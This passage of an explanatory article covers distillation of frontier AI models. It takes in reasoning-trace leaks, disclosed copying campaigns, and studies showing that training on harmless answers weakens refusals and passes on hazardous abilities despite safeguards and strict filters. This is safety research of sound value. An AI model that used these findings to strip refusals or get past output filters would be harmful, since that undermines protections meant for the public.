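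According to The Indian Express, researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, the AI safety institute MATS Research and the security company Snyk confirmed in August that protected reasoning could leak from models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three companies then changed their systems.

The researchers also compared the recovered reasoning with what several open-weight models write. For each of 90 questions, they gave the open-weight models the first few words of a closed model's reasoning and looked at how they continued. For certain prompts, Kimi K3's continuations were strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to Claude Opus.

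If all reasoning models wrote alike, DeepSeek and Inkling should also have resembled Claude, but they did not resemble it as K3 did. However, two models are a small comparison group, and the researchers say that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". K3 could have picked up the resemblance from conversations that Moonshot bought, from model-written text on the public internet, or from training methods similar to those of the American companies. Even if Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's reasoning, the resemblance would not show how much of K3's ability came from that training.

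Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, more than a week before the surge of requests that OpenAI saw on 24 and 25 July, so reasoning collected in that surge cannot have gone into the released model. Moonshot would have had very little time to train on anything collected during the weaker activity from 1 July onwards. Any resemblance between K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol must therefore come mostly from earlier collection that OpenAI has not described, or from something other than extraction.

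The case involving Claude fits the dates better, because Anthropic's count of Moonshot's exchanges begins in May. Anthropic's September count for DeepSeek covers two weeks in July, which is probably too late to have influenced a model that the researchers had tested by early August. The lack of resemblance in the DeepSeek result therefore does not contradict Anthropic's account of DeepSeek's campaign.

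## How training on copied answers weakens refusals

The disclosed campaigns mostly gathered programs, worked solutions and graded answers, so the training sets made from them probably contained very few refusals. Their effect depends on the model the copier starts with. A base model has no refusal training and does not learn to refuse from examples that contain no refusals. An instruction-tuned model already declines harmful requests, but training it on harmless answers can make it do so less often.

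### What filtering leaves in the loss

Suppose a copier collects 100,000 programming exchanges, and 300 of the answers are refusals. Some of these refuse requests that looked like attacks on a computer system, and others refuse harmless requests by mistake. The copier then keeps only answers whose programs pass an automatic test. All 300 refusals fail because they contain no program. If every other answer passes, the remaining 99,700 exchanges include no refusals.

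Before filtering, the loss had two parts:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{answers}}(\theta) + L_{\text{refusals}}(\theta)$$

Even before filtering, refusals made up only about 0.02 percent of all the tokens, assuming a typical answer has 600 tokens and a typical refusal has 40. Filtering removes all of them, so nothing in the loss rewards the student for refusing.

Nothing in it rewards helping with a harmful request either. Refusals can still weaken, because the student uses the same parameters to write programs and to refuse. Let $R(\theta)$ be the loss for refusing some harmful request, so that a higher $R$ means a less probable refusal. One small training step of size $\eta$ on the remaining answers changes $R$ by about

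$$\Delta R \approx -\eta\, \nabla R \cdot \nabla L_{\text{answers}}$$

Each gradient ($\nabla$) is the direction of change in the parameters that raises that loss fastest. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative and $R$ rises, so the step that improves the programming answers also makes the refusal less likely. If they are at right angles, the likelihood of refusal doesn't change. The company that first trained the student included terms like $R$ in its loss, which would have corrected any drift away from refusing, but the copier's loss has no such terms.

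The copier in this example never set out to remove a safeguard. It deleted 300 records because they were useless for teaching programming.

### A student that starts as a base model

A base model may respond to a harmful request with something useless, such as rambling or more questions, instead of refusing it. Training on a teacher's answers corrects this because the student learns to answer questions in general, including harmful ones.

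In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) sent 48,000 medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and trained Llama 3 8B on 25,000 of the answers at a cost of about $12. They used only the text of the answers, as a covert copier would. They then put 50 harmful medical requests to Meditron and to Llama with and without the training. An automatic classifier marked 46 percent of replies as unsafe for the untuned Llama, 66 percent for Meditron and 86 percent for the trained Llama. A larger test with 5,000 machine-written requests put the models in the same order but with smaller gaps, at 48, 49 and 65 percent.

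The student ended up less safe than the model it started from, but the study has serious weaknesses. By the study's own count, the teacher gave a substantive answer to only 14 percent of the 50 requests, yet the classifier marked 66 percent of the teacher's replies unsafe. These figures are consistent only if the classifier also flagged many refusals and warnings. The student was also a poor copy. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the untuned model's answers were closer to Meditron's than the student's were. Jahan and Sun's study is therefore better evidence about training on harmless medical answers than about copying a strong and cautious teacher.

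### A student that already refuses

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (September 2026), Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues used three teacher-student pairs of open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The teachers had 7 to 9 billion parameters and the students 2 to 3 billion. All the students had already been post-trained and refused most harmful requests, though their refusal rates varied widely.

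The training data was Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions with answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. One asks which percussion instruments are easy to learn. The researchers used about 11,400 of these examples, with a loss that gave equal weight to two goals:

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,L_{\text{reference}}(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_\theta\right)$$

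The first term rewards the student for reproducing Dolly's own answers. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities for each next token are from the teacher's. An outsider who receives only finished text cannot compute the second term. The researchers also used lightweight fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

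The study's main variable was the prompt template, the set of special markers that normally wrap each request to a chat model and show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Budathoki and colleagues trained each student once with these markers and once on plain text. They tested every student with the markers, since that is how people use such models.

The table shows how often each student complied with harmful requests from four standard test collections. The usefulness score measures how much the student's answers overlap with reference answers to ordinary instructions, averaged over four sets.

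| Student and training | AdvBench (%) | JailbreakBench (%) | SORRY-Bench (%) | HarmBench (%) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 3.0 | 7.3 | 26.7 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| Llama, plain text | 3.1 | 6.0 | 27.4 | 29.8 | 24.8 |
| Llama, chat template | 5.0 | 8.8 | 30.9 | 39.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemma, before | 0.0 | 1.5 | 16.0 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| Gemma, plain text | 0.0 | 1.5 | 19.2 | 14.3 | 23.6 |
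| Gemma, chat template | 4.0 | 6.5 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 30.2 |
| Qwen, before | 0.0 | 2.8 | 36.3 | 17.7 | 22.5 |
| Qwen, plain text | 1.1 | 3.3 | 34.9 | 17.8 | 24.0 |
| Qwen, chat template | 5.9 | 11.0 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 29.0 |

Training with the chat template increased harmful compliance for every student on every test, but by widely varying amounts. Gemma's rate more than tripled on SORRY-Bench, as did Llama's on HarmBench, but Llama's rose by only two points on AdvBench. Plain-text training did much less damage, except to Llama on HarmBench. It also improved usefulness less, by 1 to 5 points compared with 6 to 10 for the chat template. Usefulness was measured by overlap with reference answers, which is a crude measure, and some of the gain may come from imitating Dolly's style.

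Mixing the two formats was a poor compromise. When half of Gemma's training examples used the chat template, the model kept almost all of the gain in usefulness, but it still complied with 39 percent of harmful requests on SORRY-Bench, up from 16 percent before training.

Plain-text training also looks safer than it is, because the main tests all used the chat template. When the researchers sent the SORRY-Bench requests as plain text, the Gemma student trained on plain text complied with 41 percent of them, up from 20 percent before training. The Qwen student trained on plain text complied with 58 percent, slightly more than its counterpart trained with the chat template.

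Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's template rather than the teacher's. Their figures suggest to me no such clean division.

When the student, Llama, and its teacher both used plain text or both used the chat template, the student's rate of compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench rose from 12 percent to 30 or 40 percent. When their formats differed, the rate stayed between 11 and 13 percent, regardless of which model used the chat template. Whether the formats match therefore seems to matter more than which format the student uses. Students trained with mismatched formats may have learned less from their teachers.

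The researchers also looked for changes inside the models. They recorded each model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt, and calculated a "refusal direction" from the averages for harmful and harmless prompts:

$$r = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}}{\left\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}} \right\rVert}$$

A similarity of 1 between the directions before and after training means the direction did not change. Plain-text training left the similarity at 0.97 or higher in all three students. Training with the chat template reduced it to 0.53 in Gemma, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.75 in Llama. The distance between harmful and harmless prompts along this direction shrank by about half in Gemma, 30 percent in Qwen and 9 percent in Llama.

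These measurements match behaviour only loosely. Llama changed least internally but had the largest increase on HarmBench. A small experiment gives some evidence that the direction affects behaviour. Adding the original direction back into the students trained on plain text reduced their harmful compliance, in Llama's case from 15 to 5 percent. But the test used only 40 prompts, so Llama's drop amounts to four answers.

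The researchers trained the student models only on harmless everyday instructions, not on the large sets of code, mathematics or reasoning that copiers mostly want. They did not test training that changes all of a student's parameters, and they used automatic judges to score all the answers. The results show that distillation on harmless data can weaken refusals, but they give little idea of how much weaker refusals would be in a commercial copy.

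### An older problem with fine-tuning

Refusals can weaken in this way without any teacher model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) summarizes a 2023 study of the effect by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat both gave more harmful answers on average after fine-tuning on Dolly and Alpaca, another collection of general instructions. Later researchers saw the same effect after training a Llama 2 model on school mathematics, which is closer to what copiers collect.

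The effect also occurs in models that take sound as input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmful compliance rose from single digits to as much as 87 percent. The highest figure is a worst case, because the researchers fine-tuned on harmless recordings selected for their closeness to harmful ones.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how little harmless data it takes to weaken a model's refusals. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Alpaca examples and compared its compliance with harmful requests to its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing earns about 25 percent.

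| Training | Unsafe answers (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 |
| 100 examples, all parameters | 75.4 | 55.0 |
| 5,000 examples, all parameters | 71.2 | 28.0 |
| 100 examples, lightweight | 2.4 | 68.2 |
| 5,000 examples, lightweight | 44.8 | 65.3 |

Training on a hundred harmless examples raised the model's rate of unsafe answers from 6 to 75 percent, but it also lowered its MMLU score by almost 14 points. After 5,000 examples, the model scored little better than chance. A copier who wanted a capable model would discard these students. The lightweight run with 5,000 examples is more relevant, because that student kept nearly all its general knowledge and still gave unsafe answers to almost half the harmful requests. Under the same lightweight training, a Qwen model's rate of unsafe answers rose only from 7 to 9 percent.

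Conflicting gradients explain part of the damage. Guo and colleagues trained all of a model's parameters on the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with refusing, and 53 percent of its answers were unsafe, compared with 76 percent when they used random examples. Most of the increase in unsafe answers remains unexplained.

The researchers think the student still recognizes harmful requests, but that this recognition no longer controls its answer. In the aligned Llama model, signs of an approaching refusal grow stronger from layer to layer and dominate in the last layers. After harmless fine-tuning they still grow, but signs of compliance appear earlier and become stronger. Starting the student's reply with an apology greatly reduced unsafe answers, from 60 to 2 percent in one version of the model. This would be hard to explain if training had erased the ability to refuse.

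In another experiment, they copied the final layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 97 percent of the original preference for refusing. This is weak evidence about where the damage lay, because a model calculates its next token directly from the final layer, so the swap would have restored most of that preference in any case.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour without erasing it. In the September distillation study, Llama's results fit this account well because its internal separation of harmful and harmless prompts barely shrank, but Gemma's fit less well because it lost about half of that separation.

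### When refusals survive

Other experiments found much less damage. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that careless training causes most of the damage. When they trained Llama 2 7B Chat on the Dolly dataset, smaller and steadier changes to the parameters reduced unsafe answers from 16 percent to under 5 percent without making the model less useful. Averaging the parameters during training, which keeps the student close to where it started, lowered the rate to about 3 percent. Neither method needed safety examples.

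The choice of harmless data also made a large difference. After training on Alpaca, the model gave unsafe answers 18 percent of the time. With Orca, a third instruction collection, the rate was 0 percent after 15,000 examples and 0.2 percent after 50,000. OpenAI models wrote the answers in both collections, yet only Alpaca noticeably weakened safety. Kim and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. They also measured safety here by searching for refusal phrases, which can count an answer as safe when it apologizes and then helps anyway.

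Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that training on ordinary harmless data left refusals close to their starting level. Refusals weakened much more when training rewarded the model for answering harmless prompts it had previously refused.

Some kinds of training may avoid the problem because they don't imitate a teacher's text. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers can improve reasoning without weakening safety. A copier who uses the teacher only to grade the student's attempts, as DeepSeek did with Claude in part of its campaign, is doing something similar. But the teacher's grades are judgments rather than automatic checks, so the result may not carry over.

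Published rates of unsafe answers after training on harmless data range from zero to almost 90 percent. The experiments differ in their models, data, judges and intensity of training, so no single figure is enough to predict what will happen to a particular copy. Training that does nothing to protect refusals puts them at risk, but a model does not always lose them.

### Why prevention depends on the copier

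A small number of safety examples can repair the damage. Guo and colleagues brought unsafe answers back to zero with only 10 safety examples after training on 100 harmless ones, and with 50 after training on 5,000. The copier in the invented example threw away 300 refusals, which might have been enough if they had covered clearly harmful requests. Refusals of programming tasks would probably have taught the model to refuse a narrower range of requests. Guo and colleagues also added their safety examples in a separate round at the end, where harmless answers could not outnumber them.

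The order of training matters because a laboratory that adds its own refusal training after training on copied answers may release a model that refuses well, even if the copied answers temporarily weakened its refusals.

A developer can also protect refusals during training with lightweight fine-tuning, by keeping the changes small, or with a method designed for the purpose, such as the one in *Mitigating Fine-tuning Risks in LLMs via Safety-Aware Probing Optimization*. None of these is guaranteed to work. Lightweight fine-tuning protected Llama's refusals at 100 examples but not at 5,000, and the study that trained small models on o1-mini's refusals shows that even safety data can backfire.

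Safety training can also reduce a model's abilities. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns of a "safety tax" on mathematics and coding when developers do not balance the training carefully. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), fine-tuning a reasoning model on one safety dataset lowered its accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, from 49.2 to 47.5 percent. Reinforcement learning improved safety without that loss. A drop this small would hardly matter to most users, but it might matter to a laboratory trying to match its rivals' published scores.

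The teacher's owner cannot make a copier test for refusals or restore them. The copier first has to notice the problem, which tests of programming or general usefulness will not reveal. In the September study, the template that made every student more useful also made it more compliant with harmful requests, so anyone choosing between the students on usefulness alone would have picked the less safe one each time. A copier who does restore refusals also decides what the student should refuse. DeepSeek's requests for "censorship-safe" answers about dissidents and party leaders suggest that its choices would differ from Anthropic's.

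## How harmless answers pass on dangerous abilities

The danger of a missing refusal depends on what the model can do. A student that complies with a request for help with a cyberattack but writes programs that don't run is of little use to an attacker. Refusals and filters are meant to keep dangerous help out of the teacher's answers, but a student may still learn much of what it needs for forbidden tasks from permitted answers.

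### Skills that serve both kinds of task

Much of the work in a harmful project is ordinary. In the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September, an operator it links to Russian espionage used AI to extract and organize hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Extortionists used Claude to make sense of unfamiliar software and to build tools that exported records in bulk. A company moving its own records to a new supplier needs the same work, so a model that has learned to do it for the company can also do it for a thief.

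OpenAI applies the same argument to training. A model that helps defenders find weaknesses in software could also help an attacker exploit them, so a student model trained on many harmless programming answers may learn skills that are also useful for attacks.

The approximation used earlier for refusals shows how this can happen. Let $H(\theta)$ be the student's loss on good answers to some hazardous task, so that a lower $H$ means a more capable student. One small training step on harmless answers changes it by about

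$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \nabla H \cdot \nabla L_{\text{answers}}$$

Tasks that use the same skills tend to have gradients that point in similar directions. When they do, the product is positive and $H$ falls, so the student gets better at the hazardous task even though no example mentions it.

A filter that judges each exchange separately can't prevent harmless answers from passing on dangerous abilities. It correctly lets five thousand harmless answers through, but the student model learns from all of them together, on the copier's own computers, where the provider can't see the training.

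### An experiment with harmless questions

In January 2026, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues tested how much ability spreads in this way in one hazardous area of science (*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*). Their teacher model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its normal safeguards. They asked it thousands of questions from a neighbouring field, which it answered because they were harmless.

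The researchers first had an AI model rate how useful each topic could be for causing harm, and dropped any topic rated above low. Any gain is therefore unlikely to have come from dangerous material that slipped past the safeguards. They then trained four open-weight models on the answers. These models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 8 to 72 billion parameters.

Each student model attempted eight hazardous tasks before and after training. The researchers also bypassed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards and gave it the same tasks, to measure how well the strong model could do if it complied. The students needed no bypass because the researchers had started with downloadable models that had already undergone refusal removal, which stops a model from declining harmful requests.

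To express the results, the study uses the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between the weak and the strong model that training closes:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{m_{\text{trained}} - m_{\text{weak}}}{m_{\text{strong}} - m_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $m$ is a model's score on a task. Suppose, with invented scores, that the student gets 2.0 before training and 2.8 afterwards, and that the strong model gets 4.0:

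$$\text{PGR} = \frac{2.8 - 2.0}{4.0 - 2.0} = \frac{0.8}{2.0} = 40\%$$

The student has closed two fifths of the gap to the strong model. A student that got worse would have a negative PGR, and one that overtook the strong model would have a PGR above 100 percent. The measure is relative, so it doesn't show how dangerous either model is. If the strong model is itself poor at the task, closing two fifths of the gap may be a very small improvement.

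Averaged over the eight tasks, the largest Llama model, Llama 3.3 70B, recovered 38.8 percent of the gap (rounded to about 40 percent in the study's summary). The smallest student, Llama 3.1 8B, recovered 24.7 percent.

Some of the improvement might have come from extra training of any kind, so the researchers ran two comparisons. They trained the student on questions and answers that the open-weight model had written itself, and separately on science textbooks. Both led to small gains at best and sometimes made the student worse, even though the textbooks contained more text than Claude's answers. The stronger teacher evidently contributed something that the students could not supply themselves. But the textbooks were only at school and undergraduate level, so this result does not rule out larger gains from more advanced public material.

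### Teacher, quantity and subject

The table gives the main results for Llama 3.3 70B. All percentages refer to the gap between the untrained Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last four rows come from experiments with a different way of writing the questions, which may be why the nearest subject scores a little below the main result.

| Training material | Teacher | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers, main experiment | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.8% |
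| Harmless answers on the same topics | Claude 4 Opus | 71.1% |
| Harmless answers, nearest subject | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.7% |
| Harmless answers, neighbouring subject | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.6% |
| Harmless answers, three more distant subjects | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.4% to 16.9% |
| Harmful answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9% |

The teacher's strength made the largest difference. The researchers collected answers on the same harmless topics from successive Anthropic and OpenAI models, and within each company's series, every newer teacher produced a better student. With Claude 4 Opus as its teacher, Llama recovered 71.1 percent of the gap on average and about 180 percent on one task.

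These figures show that Llama nearly matched a leading model from less than a year earlier. They do not show that it came close to Opus, which is newer and stronger than that model. In the invented example, a student with a PGR of 71 percent would score 3.42. If the newer teacher scored 5.0, the student would have closed 1.42 points of the original 3.0-point gap, or 47 percent.

When a company improves its model for legitimate scientific work, the model's harmless answers also become better training data for copies, even if the company never relaxes a filter.

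More data helped, but on some tasks the student was still improving at 10,000 examples, the most the researchers tried, while on others it stopped improving after 500. The disclosed campaigns collected far more examples than that, but their prompts were mostly about other subjects, and the subject of the harmless answers mattered a great deal.

The gain fell steeply as the subject became less related to the hazardous tasks. The two nearest subjects recovered 33.7 and 28.6 percent, with standard errors of 3.6 and 4.9 points, so there may be no real difference between them. The three more distant subjects recovered much less, and the one that seemed least related gave the largest gain of the three. Shared skills do not always follow the names of academic fields, so a provider would find it hard to tell from a subject's name which harmless answers to worry about.

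This comparison is also evidence that the main result didn't come only from the student learning to write like Claude and the grader favoring that style. The answers on distant subjects were similar in length and layout, so a student trained on them should have improved just as much if style were the cause, but it did not.

### What the safeguards prevented

Blocking harmful answers did reduce the danger. Llama recovered 50.9 percent of the gap when it trained on harmful answers and 33.7 percent when it trained on harmless ones from the nearest subject, so safeguards that stopped every harmful answer would have removed about a third of the gain. The benefit may be larger against a real copier, who would have no reason to filter the harmful answers as the researchers did. To avoid training on the test, they removed everything that mentioned the specific subjects of the eight tasks.

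A better teacher model outweighed this protection. Llama improved more from harmless answers by Claude 4 Opus (71.1 percent) than from harmful answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (50.9 percent).

Kaunismaa and colleagues also tried a demonstration system with much stricter external filters, which had withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks with few serious failures. The filters blocked 99.92 percent of the original harmless questions, as well as quite basic questions about the field, so someone studying the subject for legitimate reasons could hardly have used the system.

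Even so, the filters allowed other harmless questions that drew on related knowledge. Training Llama on about 4,000 answers to those questions brought it to 49.0 percent, compared with 47.2 percent after training on ordinary harmless answers from a Claude model without the filters. A system can be very good at withholding dangerous answers and still not hinder this kind of copying.

The steep decline across subjects leaves providers one option, which is to restrict a fairly narrow range of harmless material close to each hazard. The strict filters give some idea of the drawbacks.

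### How far to trust the scores

An AI model graded each answer by comparing it, stage by stage, with reference answers to the same task. It gave scores from 0 to 8, where 4 meant the answer was as good as the references. Other AI models had written the references, so an answer that scored 4 was not necessarily correct.

The researchers checked the grader against human specialists, who chose the answer more likely to work in each of 120 pairs, covering four of the eight tasks. The grader's choices matched theirs 88 percent of the time. An older method, which counts how many expected technical terms an answer contains, matched 75 percent of the time. Simply choosing the longer answer would have matched 72 percent of the time, so the grader's improvement is real but smaller than a comparison with chance (50 percent) would suggest. Length could also have distorted the main result, so the researchers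 kept the answers of all the models to a similar length.

The grader was weaker at finding subtle errors. When the researchers planted realistic mistakes in good answers, it lowered the score for only about half of them, though the older method detected just one in ten. A single wrong detail can make a whole set of instructions useless, so a student model that had learned to write convincing instructions with hidden errors would score higher than its actual ability justified.

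A test on harmless tasks with known solutions gives some reassurance about the grader. It gave expert-vetted published procedures an average of 4.6, Claude's answers 2.6 and Llama's 0.8, so it evidently does not just reward answers for sounding like Claude. The count of technical terms put the published procedures level with Llama's answers and far below Claude's, which suggests that the count mostly measures whether an answer uses the words an AI model would use. By that count, Llama recovered 61.5 percent of the gap in the main experiment. The grader's lower figure of 38.8 percent is better, but the difference shows how much such results depend on the grading method.

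The evidence is also limited to eight tasks in one field, and the gains differed widely between tasks. Nobody carried out the instructions, so the scores compare the written answers rather than the results of following them. A student model that closes 40 percent of a gap in scores has therefore not necessarily gained 40 percent of the ability to do harm.

The campaigns of 2026 collected answers from Claude models newer than any teacher scored above. The trend in the study suggests that these newer teachers would pass on more, but the study used the same student with every teacher. A copier today would also start with a better student, which might have less left to learn or might learn more from each answer.

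Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting distillation as dangerous. But the study is also unflattering about what the company's own filters can achieve, so its findings only partly serve Anthropic's interests.

### Ability without refusals

The experiment tests whether harmless answers pass on dangerous abilities. It cannot show whether they also weaken refusals, because the students had no refusals left to weaken. If the students had kept their refusals, many would have declined the tasks, and a low score would not have shown that they lacked the ability.

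A student model with intact refusals could well have gained the same ability and declined to use it. Those refusals would offer protection while people used the model through a company's service, but much less once the company had published the weights. A laboratory that restores refusals after training a model on copied answers leaves the new ability in place.

The students seem to have gained a mixture of knowledge and skill. For four of the tasks, the researchers checked how often Llama's answers followed a correct overall method. On one task, the share rose from zero to 11 percent after training, although the training data covered only harmless topics. On another, it fell from 23 percent to zero, and on the other two it hardly changed. These figures are rough, with only 40 answers per task, but they show that training can remove facts as well as add them. When the researchers included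 the correct method in the prompt, the trained student generally used it as well as the untrained one, or better, which suggests that its general competence had improved.

A person who already has part of the necessary knowledge may get more help from such a student model than its unaided scores suggest.

### What exact reasoning adds to cyber skills

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered without the long hidden reasoning that later models produce, so the January study doesn't show what a student would learn from that reasoning. OpenAI examined this in an internal study it described on 20 November 2026. The teacher in that study worked on programming and defensive security tasks, which are closer to what copiers collect than the subject of the January study.

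OpenAI began every training run with the same pretrained student. One version learned from the teacher's final answers, reasoning summaries and use of software tools, which are what a customer normally sees. The other had the teacher's exact reasoning. OpenAI trained both with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and compared them on cyber benchmarks.

After the fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better. After reinforcement learning, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, it led only when both students could use the most computing power OpenAI tested. With less, the student trained on summaries was ahead. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports the first student's lead at higher levels of computing power, but not the second's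 lead at lower levels. Neither account gives benchmark scores, so they show which student did better, but not by how much.

Computing power here means what a model may use while it answers, mostly by writing out more working. That suggests one explanation for the reversal. Suppose the exact reasoning taught one student to write 8,000 tokens of working for a hard problem, and the summaries taught the other to write 3,000. The first student would run out of room before reaching an answer if the limit were 4,000 tokens, but with a limit of 16,000 it could finish, and the longer working could help it answer correctly.

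OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of offensive cyber abilities. The results partly support this. The exact reasoning did help at the larger computing budget, which a determined attacker would presumably pay for. But reinforcement learning had already removed the advantage at smaller budgets, and O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes that reinforcement learning as "lightweight". A laboratory competing with OpenAI would probably do much more of it. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that students trained without the full hidden reasoning can achieve equivalent gains in reasoning after reinforcement learning.

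OpenAI compared two copies with each other, which shows how much the exact reasoning adds to what the visible answers already teach, but not how much cyber ability the visible answers pass on by themselves. Measuring that would require comparing both copies' scores with those of a model not trained on the teacher's outputs. If ordinary programming answers already provide most of the gain, hiding the reasoning protects only the rest.

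### How far from the subject can the answers be?

Anthropic claims that dangerous biological and cyber abilities rise even when the collected exchanges hardly touch those subjects. This claim is broader than either study supports. Without published figures, outsiders cannot tell which student models Anthropic trained, how little the exchanges touched those subjects, or how large the increase was.

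The claim is easy to believe for cyber abilities, because an attacker needs the programming and tool use that the campaigns mostly collected. The claim about biology is harder to reconcile with the January results, in which the gain shrank quickly as the harmless subject became less related to the hazardous one. If answers about a neighbouring science pass on so little dangerous ability, repaired programs should pass on even less.

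Both findings could be right. The January students were trained on finished answers from a model without long hidden reasoning, so they missed the general benefit that Anthropic expects from captured reasoning. A student that has learned to check intermediate results and abandon bad approaches can do so in biology as well as in programming. The campaigns were also thousands of times larger than the January training sets. Answers on distant subjects did pass on some ability in that study, and a small effect per example might add up, although some of the January tasks stopped improving after 500 examples.

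The improvement in biology may also have been real but slight. A student model that does a little better on a biology test after training on programs has gained a dangerous ability only if it was already close to being useful to someone who meant harm.

The disclosed campaigns do not show whether harmless answers pass on dangerous abilities. Zhipu's campaign is the most likely place to find evidence, but it collected solutions to computer security puzzles directly, so strong cyber results from Zhipu's GLM-5.3 would not show that the ability had spread from unrelated answers. A clearer test would train one student model on a typical campaign's mixture of programming and data analysis, once with the teacher's reasoning and once without, and measure its biological and cyber abilities before and after each run. Anthropic's description suggests that it has already run a similar test. If so, outsiders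 would learn more from even the approximate size of the increase than from another count of exchanges.

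## Which safety behaviours pass from teacher to student

OpenAI warns that a copy may lack its teacher's safeguards. This warning is less certain to hold when the student trains on the teacher's refusals, or when the two models are so closely related that even unrelated text might pass on a trait.

### Training on the teacher's refusals

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (February 2026) describes an attempt to teach small models with o1-mini's refusals. The researchers wanted to improve refusals in languages other than English, which refusal training tends to neglect. They sent o1-mini 28,190 risky prompts in ten languages and trained a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model on the answers. All three students already refused most harmful requests before this training.

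The researchers then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages. GPT-4o labelled each reply safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant). o1-mini gave unsafe replies 3.1 percent of the time, less often than any of the students did before training.

| Student | Unsafe replies before (%) | After training on all the teacher's answers (%) | After training on plain refusals only (%) |
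|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Gemma's rate roughly quadrupled in each of five runs. Qwen's increase was small but just as consistent. Llama's increase was probably noise, since three of its four runs ended slightly below the starting rate of 12.5 percent. In those three runs, Llama produced more invalid replies instead, and its share of safe replies fell from 77 percent to about 71 percent. Larger models from the same families, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe. The rate rose from 3 to 12 percent for a Llama 2 model and from 5 to 12 percent for a Gemma 3 model, but by less than one percentage point for a larger Qwen model.

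Only four of the ten test languages (English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali) had appeared in the training data, so the test partly measured whether refusals carried over to new languages. In Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, the languages with the least text available for training, the share of Qwen's replies that were unsafe rose from 8 to 14 percent. Some of this increase was a side effect of better language skills. Before training, 87 percent of Qwen's Swahili replies were invalid. Afterwards, more made sense, and some of the newly coherent replies were harmful.

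The researchers offer three explanations for the damage. The best supported is that many of the teacher's answers were not plain refusals. An AI classifier labelled 57 percent of the answers plain refusals and another 33 percent "boundary" answers, which stay safe but discuss the sensitive subject at some length, such as a careful reply to a loaded question about a dictator. The teacher, o1-mini, uses reasoning to work out how far such a reply should go. The student is trained only on the finished reply, so it may learn to engage with dangerous subjects without learning where to stop.

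To test this, the researchers trained new students on the plain refusals alone. Llama's unsafe replies fell by more than half and Qwen's by almost a third, leaving both safer than before training. This is good evidence that refusals can transfer. It is weaker evidence that boundary answers in particular make students less safe, because the researchers also removed the remaining 10 percent of the data, which includes replies in which o1-mini complied with a harmful request. The choice of data does not explain why Gemma still ended up more than twice as unsafe as before training.

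Another explanation is that students magnify their teacher's weaknesses. The researchers support this explanation with earlier work on gender bias, but they do not trace any student's failure to a failure of o1-mini.

They consider the third cause, catastrophic forgetting, the most important. A neural network tends to lose old abilities while it learns a narrow new task. The students did forget something, since their accuracy on school mathematics fell by 5 to 8 points. But Llama and Qwen lost about as much accuracy when they trained on plain refusals, and they became safer. Forgetting may have contributed to the loss of refusals, but the mathematics scores are a poor measure of it.

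### Training on safety reasoning

Other researchers give the student the teacher's reasoning about a request along with the answer. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied a method of this kind, deliberative alignment, which they credit to 2025 work by Guan and colleagues. It has four steps:

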